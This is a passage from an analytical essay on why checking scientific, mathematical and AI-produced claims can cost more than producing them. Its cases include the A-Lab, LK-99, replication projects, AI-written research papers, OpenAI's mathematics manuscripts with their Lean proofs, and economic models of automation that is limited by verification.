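The critics were largely right about novelty. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of its targets. Whether the A-Lab made its intended materials depends partly on how success is defined. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of the target as a success, while the critics count it as a known material that the A-Lab mistook for a new one, so both can be describing the same powder. The two sides also disagree about the data. The team says that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, while the critics proposed mixtures of known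 compounds for several of them. The team had the original measurements and the critics did not, which is a reason to give its later fits some weight.

### Why LK-99 was quicker to refute

In July 2023, researchers in South Korea posted two preprints about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed that it was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127 °C. All known superconductors needed extreme cold or enormous pressure, so a real discovery would have been one of the most important in physics for decades. Less than four weeks later, most specialists were convinced that the claim was wrong.

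The recipe was cheap and used common ingredients, a furnace and a few days of heating, so many university laboratories could try it straight away. The prediction was also clear, since a superconductor has no electrical resistance and expels magnetic fields, and physicists have standard ways to measure both. Because the discovery would have been so important, dozens of groups dropped other work to test the claim. Few people would have done that for the A-Lab's 41 oxides and phosphates, even if all of them had been new.

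The first failed replications did not settle the matter, because the Korean group's supporters could say that the other laboratories had made bad samples. Explaining what the Korean group had seen helped more. The samples contained copper sulfide as an impurity, which changes structure at about 104 °C, close to the temperature at which LK-99's resistance had dropped sharply. The pieces that partly floated above a magnet were behaving like ordinary magnetic material. A team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart then grew LK-99 crystals without copper sulfide and found that they were insulators.

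LK-99 was refuted quickly, but not necessarily cheaply. Dozens of laboratories working for three weeks may have spent more than one laboratory working for a year, though nobody seems to have added up the total. LK-99 was not quick to produce either. Its discoverers say they first made it in 1999, which is the "99" in its name.

### What it costs to repeat experiments

Most experimental claims attract much less attention than LK-99 and are much harder to repeat. The best record of the costs comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2021 with about $2 million of funding. Its organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50 from 23 papers. That comes to about $40,000 per completed experiment, including the work on experiments they had to abandon.

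Much of the difficulty came before the lab work began. Timothy Errington and colleagues, who led the project, reported that none of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for them to write a protocol without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors were unhelpful or didn't reply. Only four experiments had public data that the team could use to calculate how large a replication needed to be. Once the lab work began, two thirds of the protocols needed changes, for example because cells didn't grow as expected, and the team couldn't make all of the changes.

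In the completed experiments, the effects were typically much smaller than the original effects, with a median reduction of 85% for positive results. These experiments may not be typical of all 193 experiments, since those with missing details or whose original authors were unhelpful were less likely to be completed.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which released its results in 2025, tried to avoid some of these problems by choosing experiments that used three common methods. More than 50 laboratories planned to repeat 60 experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers, each in three laboratories. They obtained valid results for 47 experiments, from 97 replications instead of the planned 180. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated successfully, depending on the criterion. Repeating an experiment in three laboratories provides better evidence than repeating it in one, but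 makes each check more expensive.

### Why a failed replication does not refute a claim

A replication tests the original claim along with many assumptions about the replicators' materials, equipment and skill. If it fails, the claim or any of the assumptions could be wrong. The original researchers may have used a different strain of mouse, or never written down a step because they all did it automatically.

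Chance matters too. Suppose that a claim has an even chance of being true, and that a replication has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of appearing to find one that doesn't exist. If the replication fails, the probability that the claim is true falls to

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95),

or about 17%. That is strong evidence against the claim but falls well short of refuting it. A second failure lowers the probability to about 4%, provided the two failures are independent. If both laboratories bought the same faulty reagent, the second failure adds very little.

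A claim such as "this recipe can produce a superconductor" is also an existence claim, so no number of failed samples can rule out that a slightly different temperature would work. The copper sulfide was important in the case of LK-99 because it let physicists explain the original observations without superconductivity, which left little reason to keep looking for the right temperature.

### Papers written by AI agents

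Experiments in AI research run on computers and need no laboratory materials, but checking them can still take a lot of expert time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 each for model use, and further computing credit. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

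The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with very little help. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, gave up on them within ten hours and wrote papers about negative results. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, found that they did not work, and concluded that no signal inside the model would work better. The paper's reviewer called this "proof by example", the error of inferring a universal claim from a handful of cases.

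Each agent spent between $1,000 and about $1,200, well under half of its model budget. The reviews took experts days, and Kirgis and colleagues say this is why they could study only two papers. The reviewers had already worked on the same questions for months, which helped them find the faults quickly. They knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods, but the faults they describe are serious enough that this probably made little difference. The agents' code could reproduce every reported number with one script. This helps verify the numbers, but the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and the conclusions, which a script cannot check.

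The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. However, it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think such reviewers could help train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the reviewer recognises bad papers or rejects every paper.

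Ordinary peer review would be a weaker check. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many AI-written papers and publicise only those that are accepted. If each bad paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

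Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, including Opus 5. If the papers improve, reviewing them could take longer. The experts could reject these two just by reading them, but they would probably want to rerun some of the experiments before relying on a plausible positive result.

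### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for a closer look. An agent noticed that one of these genes was next to a series of short repeated DNA sequences, a little like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic estimates that the same search would take an expert weeks or months.

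The claims in the announcement differ greatly in how hard they are to check. The repeated sequences are the easiest to check, because a biologist who knows their location can look them up in the database.

It is much harder to establish that nobody had found them before. Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that more than a year earlier they had identified the feature Anthropic describes as Claude's main contribution. They had not published it, so even a perfect search of the literature would have missed their work. His account is compatible with Anthropic's statement that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

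Mestre's group had also used Claude for three years and shared key findings with it. He worries that this material went into the training of later models and helped Claude find the system. Anthropic denies this, saying it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the unpublished work. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they must rely on Anthropic's word. The sequences can't settle the question, because they would look the same however Claude had found them.

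The claim that attracted the most attention, that the system might become a tool for editing genes, is also the slowest to check. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called the finding preliminary. Human scientists have carried out the laboratory experiments so far, and the results have not been peer reviewed. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and finding out will take many more experiments, which the 21-hour search does not shorten.

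### Which costs AI can lower

AI can greatly reduce the work of re-analysing existing data. Members of the A-Lab's group have since built a tool, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), that tries many combinations of known compounds and refines each one against the measured pattern. When more than one fits, it reports several possible answers so that a person can choose between them or order another test. This is much closer to what Leeman and colleagues did by hand. Trying so many combinations takes a lot of computing. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes a faster method, in which a model proposes a few likely compounds and only those go through full refinement.

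Searching the literature should also take less work. An AI system that looked for earlier reports of each A-Lab target, including disordered versions, might have found many of the matches before the paper came out. It could also help plan replications by listing every missing detail that a replicator of a cancer paper would have to ask about, but it can't supply those details if the original authors never recorded them.

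No analysis can recover information that the measurement didn't capture. If two crystals have nearly identical X-ray patterns, even the best software cannot tell them apart. Researchers then need another technique, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that scatter X-rays almost equally but requires a reactor or a particle accelerator. Repeating the synthesis would not help, because the new powder would produce the same ambiguous pattern.

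Robots can reduce the labour of making samples, as the A-Lab did, but each of its samples still spent four hours at full temperature in a furnace. Cells and animals take as long to grow as before. In medicine, the main limit is often the number of people a trial needs. Suppose 10% of patients have a heart attack within five years, and a new drug is expected to reduce that to 8%. A trial needs about 6,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. If AI could pick out patients with a 20% risk, and the drug still reduced risk by a fifth, to 16%, about 2,900 would be enough. The trial would cost much less, but it would still take five years.

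## Refereeing mathematical papers written by AI

Checking a mathematical proof requires no lab experiments or clinical trials, and in principle everything the checker needs is on the page. But nearly two months after OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, nobody seems to have counted how many are correct.

An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. A result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If the failed attempts took as long, the total is about 32 hours per family, still very little for problems that some people had studied for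 decades.

### What mathematicians have found so far

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by machine. If each family has one main result, about 156 have such a proof and 216 don't. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could have problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) notes that the company calls the manuscripts raw research data.

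Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three, none of which had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

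Mathematicians have so far described samples of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill a guide of about 40 pages. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

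Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results OpenAI posted to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by OpenAI's mathematics advisory group, but the group says that its involvement does not validate them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

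### The Navier–Stokes proof

A month before the manuscripts came out, OpenAI claimed a much more famous result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's paper concludes that it can. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved.

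IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on this proof for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Another model then took 17 hours to write a version in Lean.

The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the AI's 166-page proof is technically correct but find it very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says it "doesn't teach us much" for now, but he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

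On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. This is part of another Clay Institute prize problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof is 1,147 pages long, nearly seven times the length of the Navier–Stokes paper, and OpenAI has not released it. A committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that it is correct. This will save other people from studying the proof if it is wrong, but nobody else can help check it until it is released.

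### Why a written proof is slow to check

Computer scientists treat proofs as the standard example of easy checking because they have in mind proofs with every step written out. Mathematicians usually leave out steps they expect an expert to fill in, so the reader has to reconstruct them. After trying ten research problems in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

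The Navier–Stokes paper contains a typical skipped step, which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, quote. The proof adds up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers. The paper states that taking four extra derivatives limits the term for a pair k to a multiple of 1/(1 + |k|)³, where |k| is the pair's distance from (0, 0), and that the sum is therefore finite. To confirm this, the reader has to work out that:

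- the four derivatives shrink each term by four powers of |k|, but an earlier division loses one of them, which leaves three;
- about 2πr pairs lie between distance r and distance r + 1, so together they contribute roughly 2πr × 1/r³ = 2π/r²;
- the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … of the terms 1/r² is finite.

An expert can do this in a minute, but 166 pages contain a great many such steps, and the proof is valid only if every step is correct.

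Experts can also fill in a step that is wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that region aside, coloured the rest, and then tried to free a colour for it by taking a connected patch of regions in two colours, say red and green, and swapping the colours within it. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap works alone, but the first can alter the patch that the second relies on, and two neighbouring regions can then end up the same colour.

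Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published a map in 1890 on which the method fails. Anyone could then confirm the flaw by following Kempe's instructions on Heawood's map. (The theorem is true, but nobody proved it until 1976.)

Kempe's case is a reason to be careful with the blogger thezvi's argument, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that OpenAI's internal verification must be pretty good. He reasons that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, and that if the verification were poor, they would have found a lot more by now. This is some evidence, particularly for the most prominent results, but it is much weaker for manuscripts that few people have tried to read.

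Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how much work refereeing can take even when the author cooperates. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by a grocer's stack of oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof with about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations.

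The journal published the proof, and Hales started a project to write a formal one. He expected it to take about 20 person-years, close to the 20.5 that the seL4 kernel's proof took. He and 21 co-authors completed the project in 2014, eleven years later. One part of the machine check took about 5,000 processor-hours. If the 17 hours for the Navier–Stokes proof are typical, AI has made writing a formal proof much easier.

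### What a Lean proof settles

If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no added axioms, the formal statement follows from the usual axioms of mathematics. As with seL4's specification, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement, with the definitions it uses, means the same as the theorem in the paper.

The Navier–Stokes problem shows how much can depend on one condition. The flow must have finite total energy. Suppose someone left this out of the formal statement. A fluid whose velocity at the point (x, y, z) and time t is

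(x, y, −2z)/(1 − t)

satisfies the equations with a suitable pressure. It starts out smooth, and its speed becomes infinite at t = 1. Lean would accept a proof of this, but the flow has infinite energy and doesn't solve the prize problem.

Reading statements is still much less work than reading proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a 249-page document that OpenAI published in August 2026, with ten results and a formal proof of each in Lean. A reader who trusts Lean can skip most of those pages and concentrate on the ten theorems and their definitions.

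A valid Lean proof of a statement does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

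They found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. In the step with the four extra derivatives, the closest Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker bound. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

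If so, the mismatch doesn't threaten the main theorem, but mathematicians who use the intermediate four-derivative bound in their own work would be relying on a step that the Lean proof does not establish. The three withdrawn manuscripts show how an error in one proof can spread to others that build on it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating every mathematical text faithfully is harder than solving the halting problem, because ordinary language is ambiguous. This claim is about all texts, just as the halting problem is about all programs, and an author can still make a particular paper easier to compare with its formal version. *Unit* (2026), which describes a proof checker, recommends giving the formal proof the same structure as a detailed written one, so that a person can compare them lemma by lemma. The written proof then has to be longer than usual, so the author does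 some of the work the reader would otherwise do.

### How well models find wrong steps

When a result has no Lean proof, AI models can instead check the written proof. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent mathematics competition problems, most of which ask for a proof. Human experts, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and three rounds of review followed. A step counted as incorrect if it lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

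The experts marked 58% of the steps as correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

The marking took more than 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. Gemini took up to 15 minutes to write a solution, so the human check took at least ten times as long. Some of that time went to repeated reviews, which a less demanding check could omit.

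Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the same steps. The table gives results for four of the models. The middle column averages the share of correct steps a model accepted and the share of incorrect steps it rejected, so random guessing would score 50%. The last column is a similar average for finding the first mistake in a solution or recognising that there is none.

| Model | Judging each step | Finding the first mistake |
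|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 52.4% |

The weaker models did badly mainly because they marked almost every step as correct. Even ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open-weight model, accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input. All these models are old now, and newer ones probably do better.

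Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude judge their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a model may be able to reliably find errors in a proof written by a more capable model.

This comparison sets a low bar for checking. Suppose a model writes 58 correct steps out of 100 and then accepts all 100. It has judged 58 steps correctly, so its writing and checking scores are equal even though it has caught no mistakes. To score higher at checking, it only has to reject more bad steps than good ones. Still, the result suggests that these models found it easier to recognise some of their mistakes than to avoid making them. GPT-5's scores in the table are stronger evidence that a model can check proofs usefully.

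None of this shows that checking takes less time or computing, because the comparison measures only accuracy. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer, its score on a stricter measure of step-by-step judgement rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by a smaller model barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because a checker has to follow a proof one step at a time.

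The human experts also had the official solutions to compare with, which referees of a new theorem do not.

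## What the cases share and where they differ

Security teams, chemists and mathematicians have all received answers that took more work to check than to produce, but for partly different reasons. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What the producer claims | Who produces and who checks | What makes checking expensive | What certificate would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes | No message has a light codeword | Anyone with a coin; whoever receives the code | There are nearly 2⁵⁰⁰ messages to rule out | Nobody knows a short one |
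| Software | The program always meets its specification | Developers and AI; proof experts or reviewers | The claim covers every possible situation | A machine-checked proof |
| Security audits | These flaws are real, or no flaws remain | Scanners and auditors; developers | There are thousands of findings, and nobody can list every attack | A demonstration of each flaw, but nothing for "no flaws remain" |
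| Reports to curl | This behaviour is a vulnerability | Strangers using AI; about seven maintainers | Rejecting a plausible report means studying the code | A working demonstration, though its severity still needs judgement |
| Research reports | Every statement is true and nothing important is missing | An AI system; the reader | Each claim needs its own search, and so do omissions | Exact quotations, which show support but not truth |
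| Misinformation | For example, that vaccines cause autism | Anyone; researchers and fact-checkers | Someone has to establish the facts and reach the believers | None from the producer, but earlier research helps |
| Experiments | For example, that a powder is a new material | A laboratory; other laboratories | Repeating the work takes time, materials and expertise | Full data and methods, which help but can't replace a repeat |
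| AI-written mathematics | The theorem is true and the proof is valid | A model; mathematicians | Readers have to fill in the skipped steps | A Lean proof of a statement that people have checked |

### What makes checking expensive

Most of the cases involve a universal claim, but such claims aren't always hard to check. The proof of seL4 covers everything a user program might do, and a desktop computer can check it overnight. Checking can also be hard when the original claim isn't universal. Someone who reports a flaw to curl claims only that one flaw exists, but rejecting the report means establishing a universal claim. In 2025 the curl team rejected most reports, so it probably spent most of its checking time on rejections.

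Every case lacks a certificate at some point, which is nearly true by definition because a certificate is whatever makes an answer easy to check. The reason it is missing matters more, and that varies between cases. Chaitin's theorem rules one out for random strings, while the seL4 team could write one with years of work. For the A-Lab's results, publishing the original data would have been an easy start. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms adopt AI agents, suggests that checking should get easier as tools improve if it is hard only because nobody has invested in those tools. Better tools may therefore help with cases like the A-Lab's data, but not with random strings.

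Some certificates rule out only certain errors, so an answer that passes may still be wrong. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from physics, where a wrong sign or a broken conservation law can be enough to reject an answer.

Only the experiments and the medical research behind some refutations involve a wait that money can't shorten, such as a five-year drug trial. By contrast, the ten-million-year search for a planted codeword would take ten years with a million times as many computers.

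Having too few checkers is a different kind of problem, because it depends on the total amount of output. If an answer takes an hour to produce and ten minutes to check, the task isn't inverted, but one checker still can't keep up with seven producers. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for this. Machines check a share m of the output, and people have time for a share r of the rest, so the total share checked is

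m + (1 − m)r.

If machines check 20% of the output and people can check half of the rest, 60% gets checked. If output then doubles and the number of people stays the same, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40%. If machines can check everything, growth in output doesn't change the share that gets checked.

The shortage of checkers affects security audits, curl, AI-written code and OpenAI's manuscripts. It doesn't explain why the random code goes unchecked, because nobody could check that code even if it were the only one. The number of checkers can also grow. Gan reports that reviews at ICLR, an AI conference, have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident, so each review may be a weaker check.

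Checking is harder when the producer gains from passing off a false answer, because the checker can't rely on the producer's account of how they made it. Someone who plants a codeword, for example, can also claim to have flipped coins. This matters for misinformation and probably for bug reports that earn a reward. Checking can also be hard when the producer is honest. Kempe believed his proof of the four-colour theorem was correct, and mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake.

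The missing certificate is the only one of these causes that applies to all eight cases. In all of them, the producer can also finish without finding out whether the answer is right, which leaves that work to the checker. Someone who fills a sudoku grid with arbitrary digits leaves the same work to the checker, but the grid is quick to check.

### Comparing with the cost of a correct answer

If producing one answer costs P and a share s of answers are correct, producing a correct answer costs P/s on average. Checking one answer, which costs C, is more expensive than this only if s is greater than P/C. In some of the cases s is too low, so checking an answer does not cost more than producing a correct one.

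The random code task stays inverted because almost every attempt is correct. Contrast Security's scan does too, if its estimates are roughly right. Each finding cost 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, so the task stays inverted as long as more than one finding in 400 is real. For curl, this depends on how quickly people write reports. If each report takes two hours to check and 5% are confirmed, the task stays inverted only if a report takes less than six minutes to produce. If 15% are confirmed, the limit is 18 minutes.

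In three of the cases, checking no longer takes more work than producing an answer if the answer has to be correct. The first version of the seL4 kernel contained at least 144 defects, and the team needed the proof to find them, so much of the checking was also part of producing a correct kernel. The same is true of claims of a room-temperature superconductor, because nobody has yet produced a correct one. For vaccines and autism, giving a well-founded answer would have required the same research as refuting the false one, so the two take about equal work.

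Better AI can make a task such as writing a research report inverted again. Suppose a report has 150 claims, each with an independent 27% chance of being unsupported. The chance that every claim is supported is 0.73¹⁵⁰, or about 3 in 10²¹, so rerunning the system until it wrote a perfect report would take far longer than checking one. If the error rate fell to 1%, about 22% of reports would be perfect. At 18 minutes per run, a perfect report would take 81 minutes to produce on average, while checking one would still take ten hours or more.

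A buyer may care more about what a person would charge to do the work. At the salary assumed earlier, Cure53's audit of curl cost about $2,500 for each problem it found, enough to check 70 of the scanner's findings at $36 each. Using the scanner would be cheaper if more than one finding in 70 were real, though the two figures come from different programs and the problems may not be equally serious. Similarly, refereeing a proof of a famous conjecture is usually much less work than it would take a person to find one, even if a model wrote the proof in a few hours.

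Even when delegation is worthwhile, cheaper production may add little. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery with AI, concludes that when checking costs far more than producing, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much people can check. At Contrast's prices, producing and checking 1,000 findings costs $36,090. If producing them were free, the same money would cover only two more findings.

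### A model of automation limited by checking

Catalini and colleagues offer a general explanation in the form of an economic model. Each task in it has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is

H / (K × (A + I)),

where H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and I is private knowledge, such as a firm's own records. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify is

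w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the answer comes out, and S is the expert's experience. The whole of t counts, even if the expert does little during it, because Catalini and colleagues treat the expert as responsible for the answer until its quality is known. For the same expert, an answer that takes five years to prove right or wrong therefore costs 60 times as much to verify as one that takes a month.

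Firms automate a task if doing so costs less than a worker's wage. They can afford to verify the result if that costs less than their budget for it. This gives four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The model doesn't include a comparison between the cost of producing an answer and the cost of checking it. Checking one of Contrast's findings costs 400 times as much as producing it, but the findings are still in the safe zone if the program's owner is willing to pay $36 to check each one.

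Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can be misleading by itself. If half of all tasks are cheap to automate and the other half are affordable to verify, the gap is zero, even though nobody can afford to verify any of the automated work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from the tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone.

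They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps growing while experience may shrink. People gain experience by doing routine work and lose it over time. If AI halves the practice that juniors get, their long-run experience also halves, and verifying costs twice as much at the same wages. Experts who correct AI output also create training data that makes their own work easier to automate.

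In the model, the resulting harm is the amount of work agents do, multiplied by the share nobody verifies and by how far the agents depart from what people want. With 100 units of work, 40% unverified and a departure of 10%, the harm is 100 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 units. If the work grows tenfold and the unverified share doubles to 80%, the harm rises twentyfold, to 80 units.

Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will use unverified AI when others would bear most of the damage. They also expect pay to fall for work that is easy to measure, and profits to go to firms that can insure the results of AI work. They propose remedies including stricter liability, simulated practice for juniors and better tools for monitoring AI.

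The model describes slow experiments well but fits some of the other cases poorly. Mathematicians can start checking a 166-page proof immediately, but reading it takes hours of work, and the formula has no separate term for that. Counting reading time as part of t would hide whether more checkers could shorten the delay.

The effect of losing experience also depends on wages, which Catalini and colleagues suggest may rise faster than experience. An expert with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more per answer, so less experienced checkers would be cheaper in that case, whereas with fixed wages they would be more expensive. Wages are an input to the model, so it can't show which effect is larger.

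Evidence on whether AI reduces employment among junior workers is mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Gan found no clear effect on entry-age employment in a US labour survey, but his test doesn't measure hiring, where other studies have found an effect. It will take years to learn whether employing fewer junior workers now will reduce the number of capable checkers later.

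Other models partly support the prediction that firms will check too little. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), an organisation invests nothing in people's ability to check if it bears less than a certain share of the harm. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), however, owners who keep the amount of AI fixed don't necessarily buy too little checking. Moving some money from running AI to checking its work still makes society better off in that model.

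Catalini and colleagues also recommend keeping cryptographic records of how AI systems produce their output, and suggest that cryptocurrency systems are the easiest way to share them. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, notes that Catalini co-created the cryptocurrency project Diem, so he may be inclined to favour this solution. Such a record could prove which model wrote a manuscript, but not that the theorem in the manuscript is true.

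### Whether checking can keep up as AI improves

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that writing a plausible paper used to take so much time and expertise that the effort kept out much unreliable work. AI has weakened this filter by making papers easier to write, but it has not made checking them comparably easier. Reviewing can continue only while researchers can manage the total work, which is the number of papers multiplied by the effort of checking each one.

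Ma doubts better AI alone will solve this. He argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to examine each paper separately. Checking a long argument is also hard to split into parallel tasks, and every reader who wants to verify it has to repeat the work. People who profit from publishing can also keep using cheap, unreliable models no matter how good the best ones become.

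These reasons are convincing for human reviewers but weaker for software. Generators also have to do separate work for each paper. An argument that can't be split up takes longer to check, but a thousand copies of a program can still check a thousand papers at once. Readers don't need to repeat a check if they trust the first one, as people do with Lean. A journal with a reliable checker that takes little effort to run could also reject most of the papers from unreliable models. Ma is right that the studies he cites had no such checkers for whole papers, but much of that evidence is from 2025 or earlier, and the models have improved since.

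Ma proposes making papers easier to check. An author usually knows which evidence supports which claim, but readers have to work this out from the prose. In a "blueprint", the author draws a diagram linking the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions. Software can then flag circular arguments and unsupported claims, and a reviewer can examine one claim without reconstructing the whole paper. If a blueprint took ten hours to prepare and saved each reader two, it would save time overall once the paper had more than five readers. Ma has not yet tested whether blueprints save time, and he acknowledges that people could fabricate them too.

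The software researcher Martin Monperrus also thinks human reviewers can't keep up, but he concludes that AI should review AI-written work. He argues that review works only when the producer and the checker handle work at similar speeds, because otherwise the reviewers become overloaded and start approving work without reading it properly.

Checkers risk being overloaded when together they don't have enough time for everything they receive. Checking a piece of work and producing it can take different amounts of time without causing this, and referees have long taken hours to review papers that took months to write. Limiting submissions can also help, as curl's month-long pause did, at least temporarily.

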